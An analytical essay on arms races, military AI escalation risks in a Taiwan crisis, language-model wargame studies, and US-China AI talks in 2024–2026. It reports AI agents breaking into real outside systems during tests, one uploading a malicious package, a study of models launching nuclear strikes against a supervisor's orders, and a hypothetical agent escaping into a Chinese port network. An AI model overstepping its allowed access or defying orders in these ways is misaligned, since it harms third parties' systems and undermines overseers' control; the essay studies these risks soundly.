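The signs around Taiwan are mixed. Beckley's cost comparison suggests that defending an island is much cheaper than taking it, so a race between anti-ship missiles and landing ships might stabilise. But Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it sees what Washington calls defence as foreign interference, and some of the missiles could also hit the Chinese mainland.

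Even purely defensive purchases may not reassure other states. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about its intentions. A state that wants to prove it is peaceful must then make large concessions. Montgomery thinks states can do so without endangering themselves only when defensive and offensive weapons are distinct and neither has the advantage.

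Some scholars doubt that the balance between attack and defence matters as much as Jervis thinks. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face a security dilemma and almost always compete as a result. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) presents work by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe showing that a greater advantage for attackers does not always leave states worse off. Fearon suggests one possible reason, which is that leaders who care most about survival may be less willing to risk a war if new weapons make total defeat more likely.

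Planners can also overlook restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### When building up is the right choice

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that the first question should be whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances, rather than whether arms races cause war. If it is, the state should arm even though this might provoke a war, because its other options are worse. If it is not, the build-up leaves the state less secure and makes war needlessly likely.

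In a later book, Glaser described circumstances in which even a state that wants only security should build up its arms: attack may have the advantage, the state may be declining against a rising rival, or new technology may have made obsolete the weapons that gave it its lead. The United States fits the second case around Taiwan, where its military power is declining relative to China's, and AI could eventually make some of its older weapons obsolete. It is much less clear that attack has the advantage there.

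The right choice also depends on the adversary. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. If the adversary is arming out of insecurity, the same policy can make it more dangerous. In an earlier article, *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser complained that analysts often overlook how a military strategy changes an adversary's goals and its view of the defender's resolve.

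China may be both greedy and insecure. It wants control of Taiwan, and it also believes that the United States is trying to contain it. If so, Glaser's test would favour some parts of an American build-up over others. Missiles that can sink a landing fleet would help stop an invasion while adding relatively little to China's insecurity. Forces that could destroy China's nuclear missiles would do much less to stop a landing and would give Beijing good reason to be afraid. The test does not show how much of either to buy, and it is hard to apply when governments disagree about what their rival wants.

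### What the statistics show

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, published the best-known early study of arms races and war in 1979. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, but in only three of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, which made a few wars look like a large body of evidence.

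From 1997, Susan Sample re-examined whether arms build-ups make war more likely, using data on disputes from 1816 to 1993. She looked for periods when both rivals' military spending was growing unusually fast by their own historical standards. Disputes during these build-ups were more likely to become wars, but the link largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons are one likely reason.

Studies that begin with disputes cannot properly test deterrence, because a build-up that frightens a rival into keeping quiet leaves no dispute to count. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) tried to solve this problem by starting with pairs of "strategic rivals" between 1816 and 1993 and identifying their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes than other rivals, when they should have had fewer if arms races deterred.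 They were also more likely to go to war.

Rivals that are heading for war anyway also tend to arm, so arms races and wars could go together even if the races caused no wars. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of rivals, 20 are bitter and 80 are mild. Half of the bitter pairs and 5 percent of the mild ones go to war, whether or not they race. But 80 percent of the bitter pairs race, compared with 10 percent of the mild ones. War would then follow in 35 percent of the pairs that raced and about 7 percent of those that did not. Someone who saw only those two rates might conclude that racing made war almost five times as likely.

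Gibler and his co-authors therefore tested whether hostility explained both the arming and the fighting, using a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes. They still found that arms races were associated with disputes and war and did not contribute to deterrence, which is evidence against the claim that arms races usually keep the peace. But hostility is hard to measure, and a government may arm because it has learned something about its rival that is not in any dataset.

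These studies also provide little evidence about how dangerous a race between the United States and China would be. Most of the cases come from before nuclear weapons existed, and very few of the later ones involve two nuclear powers. An average across two centuries combines build-ups that would pass Glaser's test with those that would fail it.

### 1914 and the Cold War

Several of these dangers were present together before the First World War. German leaders thought Russia's army was becoming too strong to resist, and they feared what Russia would then do in the Balkans. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back there, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, although he does not think this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but fear of decline made them readier to risk a large war if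 Russia refused.

European leaders also believed that attack had the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been short, with fairly low losses, and most leaders expected the same of the next one. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, links both arms races and windows of opportunity to the belief that conquest is easy. In 1914 each side thought the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so waiting seemed dangerous. Trench warfare soon showed that defence was much stronger than the generals had believed.

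Fearon shows that an advantage for the side that strikes first makes a deal harder to keep. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the value of what is in dispute for each side, and striking first instead of second raised a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Then no division of what is in dispute would be safe, because at least one side would always gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage was this large in 1914, since Europe had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. But even a smaller advantage leaves less room for a deal. Unsheltered American aircraft on Okinawa give China an advantage if it strikes first, and AI may add to the pressure to strike by leaving leaders less time to decide.

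The naval race between Britain and Germany is the most famous arms race of the period, but the two navies felt little of this pressure. Jervis points out that submarines, mines and coastal defences made it foolish to attack a fleet in port, so both navies prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war. The race damaged relations between the two countries, but it did not give either a reason to strike first in the summer of 1914.

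The Cold War arms race was larger and lasted much longer, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and knew that this would not last, but it did not attack. In the later debate over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, supporters predicted catastrophe if the Soviet Union got one first, while opponents thought the American lead was large enough that the country would still be safe. Jervis uses the dispute to show that a state with a wide margin of safety does not have to match every possible advance by its rival.

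Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, neither could expect to gain from a nuclear war. In the worked example, even a state in steep decline stops wanting to fight when war would do it damage equal to half of everything at stake, and a nuclear war would have done far more damage than that.

The cost of the race might still have pushed one side towards war. Powell shows that a government may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If peace gives a state half of a total worth 1, but it must spend 0.15 on weapons to keep that half, it is left with 0.35. A war with an even chance of winning the whole total would be worth 0.4 after losses of 0.1, if it ended the need for those weapons. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was spending a very large share of its income on its armed forces, but Mikhail Gorbachev chose arms control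 and troop cuts. The United States now spends roughly 3 percent of its national income on defence and China officially spends less, so neither is under comparable pressure.

The Cold War is less reassuring about Taiwan if leaders expect a war there to stay conventional. They might then expect to lose ships, aircraft and trade, and could decide the war was worth those losses. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

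## How military AI could escalate a crisis

A war over Taiwan could start even if neither Washington nor Beijing had decided to fight one. Each might take steps it considered limited or defensive, and the other might misread them and respond more forcefully. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper recognising that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

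No war between major powers has begun because military AI escalated a crisis, so the evidence comes from surveys, war games, experiments with language models and older accidents. Some of the proposed mechanisms have much more support than others.

### Less time to decide

If a rival can find and hit your forces within minutes, you may have to use or move them before you know what the rival intends. Suppose American software detects missile launchers leaving their garrisons near the Taiwan Strait during a tense Chinese exercise. The US commander on Okinawa orders his aircraft into the air so they cannot be destroyed on the ground. Chinese software detects a mass take-off, which looks like the start of an attack on the ships in the exercise. Chinese commanders ask permission to strike the runways before the aircraft return to reload. With another day, the US commander might have seen that the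 launchers were only part of the exercise.

Haste is dangerous because most alarms would probably be false. Suppose a warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day of the crisis is one in 1,000, only about 9 percent of the system's alarms will be real. Leaders with a day to check can often find out whether an alarm is real, but if they have only ten minutes, they have to act on it or ignore it.

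Some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans expect a "hyperwar", in which fighting moves too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) warned that commanders might then hand decisions to machines for fear of losing, and find it harder to manage escalation or end the war. Kempkey and colleagues note that the superpowers kept smaller Cold War conflicts from growing partly because leaders had hours to decide.

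The Iran war provides evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but the claim that AI would also rush presidents' decisions is an inference. An invasion of Taiwan would take weeks to prepare, so Washington would have time to debate whether to intervene. In 1962, President Kennedy considered his options for six days before announcing a blockade of Cuba. Time pressure would be worst once forces were within range of each other, or after the first shots.

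### Automated systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes, before most of them recovered. Analysts use the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated military systems escalate at similar speed, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the new dangers that people expect from AI. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but the damage from a missile strike cannot be undone.

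In the Taiwan Strait, a Chinese drone might jam a Taiwanese patrol boat's radar. If the boat's defences were in automatic mode, they might classify the jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drone down. A Chinese destroyer, also in automatic mode, might then fire at the source of the shot and kill the boat's crew. Each system would have followed its instructions, and the exchange might last less than two minutes.

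The best-known test of how such forces might interact is a war game that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future in which all of them had many autonomous systems. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, recounts the moves:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
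2. American and Japanese ships exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
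5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a submarine with a crew on board. These were the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It expected the danger to be greatest when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side of the game. The United States and Japan left decisions to people and used mostly unmanned forces, which was less escalatory but let China decide when to escalate.

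This was a single game, and its players had to imagine how future machines would behave. The most important step in the account, the sinking of the submarine, came when the United States and Japan decided they had tolerated enough. The game is therefore better evidence that people may misread a machine's actions than that machines would fight a war by themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. For example, software on a US destroyer east of Taiwan might label an approaching Chinese patrol aircraft as an attacker with 94 percent confidence. If the officer in charge had 40 seconds to decide, and the software had been right in every drill, he might fire and kill the aircraft's crew of ten.

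Much simpler software has already contributed to mistaken attacks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radars, and the crew, who had very little time to decide, accepted the classification.

People do not always defer to machines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, but he relied on knowledge and doubts that another officer might not have had.

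Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to AI. In their survey experiment, whose final results appeared in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries carried out an identification task, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

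If soldiers behave like this, the riskiest period may come soon after a military gives AI tools to large numbers of people, when many have used the tools enough to trust them but not enough to know how they fail. The Pentagon is in that position now, with well over a million new users of its AI portal. But the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and trained crews could do better or worse.

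James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues more broadly that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they will replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His argument is theoretical. The accidents and the survey support the narrower point that people under pressure sometimes trust a machine when they should not.

### When an unmanned craft is lost

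If China shot down a crewed US aircraft, both governments would know they were in a serious crisis, but the loss of a drone is harder to interpret. Suppose a Chinese coastguard ship seizes an American underwater drone that is listening for submarines in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing considers this a low-risk warning because nobody has been hurt. Washington suspects that China is clearing the area before an invasion and sends a destroyer to guard the next drone, so any clash will now put sailors at risk.

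In December 2016, China took an American underwater drone near the Philippines. Washington protested, and China returned it five days later. But in RAND's wargame, China shot down unmanned aircraft, and the United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. RAND suggested that crewed forces may be a better deterrent, presumably because an attacker knows that killing people will have consequences.

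It may also be unclear whether a drone did what its owner wanted. If one cuts across the bow of a Chinese frigate, the captain cannot tell whether someone ordered the manoeuvre, the software caused it, or the steering failed. According to Breaking Defense, a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution led to the conclusion that existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are unclear for unmanned craft or do not apply to them. Such encounters will become more common as both countries buy thousands of drones. It is uncertain whether they would lead to larger clashes, because the real cases so far suggest that countries respond with restraint.

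### Entanglement and the fear of losing nuclear forces

Conventional and nuclear forces are *entangled* when they share equipment, bases or command systems, so that an attack on one also damages the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment described the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). The satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack also support conventional operations, and some communications links carry orders to both kinds of force. An enemy might attack these systems just to win a conventional battle.

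Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The victim might think the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. It might fear losing control of its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use or threaten to use them first. Or it might see that it was about to lose the warning and tracking systems it needed to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and act while they still worked.

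Caitlin Talmadge applied similar reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy submarines, air defences, missile launchers and command posts, some of which also support or protect China's nuclear forces. Talmadge argued that Chinese leaders' reaction would depend partly on how much of their nuclear force was actually in danger, and partly on what they thought the United States was trying to achieve. They would be more likely to see the attacks as a deliberate attempt to disarm them if they already believed Washington wanted to bring down the regime.

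AI could make a crisis worse by helping to find mobile launchers. Suppose American software searches satellite images for the trucks firing DF-26 missiles at Okinawa. The DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the software may not be able to tell which. After a week China has lost 30 launchers, including several that carried nuclear weapons, and a strike on a communications centre has cut off one of its nuclear brigades. American submarines are also following China's missile submarines. The Americans think they are defending an air base, but Chinese leaders might conclude that they are losing their nuclear deterrent, and put the remaining weapons on alert or threaten to use one.

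Even a small improvement in tracking could matter. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten would survive, and the chance of losing all of them would be less than one in 30,000. If the chance of destroying each launcher rose to 99 percent, only one would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be 37 percent. These figures assume that the launchers' fates are independent, although one good decoy might save many at once. The example also leaves out missiles in silos and submarines, which China has as well.

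There is no public evidence that any country can track launchers this well. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and investigators later could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Satellites and software have improved greatly since then, but submarines remain hard to find in deep water. Still, if Chinese leaders think the United States might be able to track their launchers this well, they might build more warheads or prepare to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

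Recent events are mildly reassuring. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian radar that gives warning of nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think it was preparing a disarming nuclear strike. An attack by the United States would be much more frightening. The argument about entanglement is careful and plausible, but it remains mostly theoretical.

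### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can test language models by asking them to play national leaders or their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind. In each run, one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting situations, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

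All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

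*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is the most relevant early comparison of language models with people. In a wargame, more than 100 national security experts advised a US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Language models then played the same game. Their answers overlapped considerably with the experts' answers, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

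Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of a rule that randomly turned some actions into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

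### What the prompts and scoring contribute

The rules of Payne's game help to explain these results. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A losing model could therefore recover by escalating, while a concession would normally make its position worse. Some scenarios also included the line "this opportunity may not come again". In a real crisis, a country would not automatically gain territory by using a nuclear weapon.

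Three recent studies included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Study | The model's task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | lead a country until a fixed final turn | every game |
| Touchent | advise on the last move of a game in which launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |
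| Jensen and colleagues | choose one of five responses to a written crisis | under 2% of answers |

The model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the gaps between them are far too wide for the model to have one fixed level of aggression. Payne also varied the story along with the deadline, so he could not isolate the deadline's effect.

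The third row comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which tested nine models. The opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. Language also changed some results. When one side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When it was told to write out its reasoning in English, the English rate rose to 93 percent. When it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 percent.

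The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, nearly always a threat, in 8 to 23 percent of answers. This share averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States.

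All five answers to the same crisis question agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be completely different. The study did not test human experts on the same questions, so it cannot show whether they would agree more often.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goal set in a war game has the most influence on whether AI models escalate. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their games, models playing two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute found ways out of a crisis, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They do not claim to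 have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves.

Changing a model's settings and instructions can reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small Mistral model. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But it tested only one model, and the escalation score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave up Taiwan at once would have scored very well.

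No military is known to let a language model lead a country, so none of these results is a forecast. A deployed model summarises reports or suggests options, working from its own instructions and documents. Officers can reject its output, but it still has some influence. Geist and Lohn's RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) pointed out that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people about escalation. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking how to deter an attack.

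A model's advice may also depend heavily on what its users already believe. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini whether to invade a self-governing island that the country claimed as a province. Its average score for invading was 30 out of 100. A high chance of victory raised the score by 20 points, and strong public support raised it by 23. If Chinese officers were afraid to report the PLA's weaknesses and overstated the chance of success to such a model, its advice could make their exaggeration look like independent analysis.

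### The agent intrusions of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

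Other companies had similar problems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the tests were simulations, but someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

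These were not military operations, and nobody has reported that any government mistook one for an attack. That mistake would be easier to make during a Taiwan crisis. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a port in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, while ships are gathering there. Chinese investigators find a skilled intruder, working from American computers, inside a system that an invasion would need. They have good reason to suspect that the US military is preparing to sabotage the port. The US government denies any involvement and believes its denial, because the company has not yet noticed that its agent escaped.

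Australia, an American ally that was not in a crisis, took about three months to learn the facts. In a crisis, Beijing might have only hours to do the same. The known accidents could also make false denials more believable, since a government that had ordered an intrusion could now blame a faulty AI agent.

Experience with ordinary hacking suggests that the reaction might be mild. In 2023 American officials and Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered infrastructure networks in the United States and on Guam, probably to prepare for sabotage in a war. Washington issued warnings and worked to remove the hackers, but did not retaliate with force. States constantly spy on one another's computers and have learned to tolerate much of it, but they have less practice tolerating it when they expect an invasion within days. The 2026 cases are strong evidence that AI agents can enter outside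 systems without anyone ordering it, but they provide almost no evidence about how a frightened government would respond.

### How AI could steady a crisis

Some of the same technology could make war less likely. Software that compared thousands of satellite images could show that a Chinese exercise lacked the fuel, field hospitals and civilian ferries that an invasion would need. If it cut false alarms in the earlier example from 1 percent of quiet days to 0.1 percent, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 9 percent to 49 percent. Leaders who expected reliable warning of an attack would have less reason to act on the first sign of one.

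Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If missiles will land in 30 minutes and officers need 20 to work out what is happening, the president has 10 left. Software that did the same work in two minutes would leave 28. The extra time helps only if the president uses it to think and the armed forces do not use it to shoot sooner.

Better warning is harder to achieve than these examples suggest. Developers have many pictures of ships to train software on, but no examples of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China could also study which activities the software flags and hide them, or stage them during exercises until analysts stopped paying attention.

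People also make fatal mistakes without AI. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved those on board. In the Patriot accidents, by contrast, the machine was wrong and people believed it. Using human judgement and software together could be safer than relying on either alone, provided that the crew has time to investigate when its assessment differs from the software's.

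The best-supported claim is that leaders can ignore the loss of a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response but then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found it much harder to call them off. Similarly, China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016 ended peacefully.

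If leaders routinely ignore the loss of drones, a rival may destroy more of them and eventually misjudge which loss will bring a response. Governments can also send drones on missions they would not risk pilots on, such as flying close to the Chinese coast, so there may be more clashes even if each is less serious.

Talmadge argues that new weapons do not usually cause escalation by themselves, because governments tend to buy and use dangerous technology when they have already chosen a risky strategy. On this view, how far American forces plan to strike into mainland China matters more than whether they use AI to do it. Strategy and technology are hard to separate in practice, because the same satellites and software that could reassure Washington that an exercise was not preparation for an attack could also help it find China's mobile missiles.

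## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and whether limits can be verified

A lost drone or an escaped AI agent would be less dangerous if Washington and Beijing could quickly explain it to each other, or if they had agreed not to field the riskiest systems. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have started a dialogue on AI. Washington says they have also decided to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. But they have not agreed on any verifiable limit on military AI. Their broadest promise, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is known only from an American official's account.

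### The nuclear statement of 2024

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary, which Lonergan quotes. The Chinese summary contains the same point.

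The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that detects launches, tracks submarines or advises a president how to respond. A leader who ordered a strike because of a machine's false alarm would not have broken it. Both governments also gave up little by making it. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, and there is no public evidence that either government wanted to let a machine decide. Nobody can verify the promise, but it is easy to believe because leaders have their own reasons to stop anyone or anything else from launching their nuclear weapons.

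### How AI became a subject for trade officials

The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first round under Trump was due that month.

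Diplomats and science officials led the 2024 round. The two countries' trade negotiators now do most of the coordination, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. They meet often, which makes them a fairly stable channel, and the analysis predicted that they would concentrate on export controls and rules for AI models. CNAS (2026) would have started with military AI, which it considers the most tractable subject because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Trade officials may be able to arrange meetings more easily than generals, but they have no authority over ships or the rules for using drones.

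On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. American officials proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence at the end noting that the teams also discussed AI.

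### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi visited the White House later that week. The American summary announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese summary was less specific. It said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", discuss its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. It also said that "AI must be kept under human control".

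The two governments have not agreed on a name for their talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but a Chinese official might take an "SI incident" to mean one that involves only the most advanced models. If so, Beijing might not expect a call about an ordinary image-recognition program that had mistaken a patrol boat for a missile launcher.

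Neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant a report, or what the side receiving an alert should do. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking through the intergovernmental dialogue and similar arrangements. His answer, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), did not mention the incident channel.

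Trump supported the alert system but said in September he was reluctant to add other guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list either subject.

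### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping it under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

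AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described a more specific agreement between the leaders to CNBC the following day. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

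Suppose a Chinese invasion fleet sails for Taiwan and an American admiral orders a counter-attack with 500 drones. Chinese jamming cuts the drones' links to their operators, and each drone chooses which ship to hit. Bessent's second version would allow this because a human launched the operation. His first version would forbid it if choosing a ship counts as a military decision. The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons for this kind of situation, so which version applies would determine whether the promise restricts its plans.

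"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in 2024, because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it.

| Date | Words | Scope | Who published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | nuclear use | both governments |
| September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | all AI | China |
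| 19 November 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | all AI | China |
| 20 November 2026 | no "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | major operations | Bessent |

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no promise about military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, while the agreement it reports concerns a plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention military AI either.

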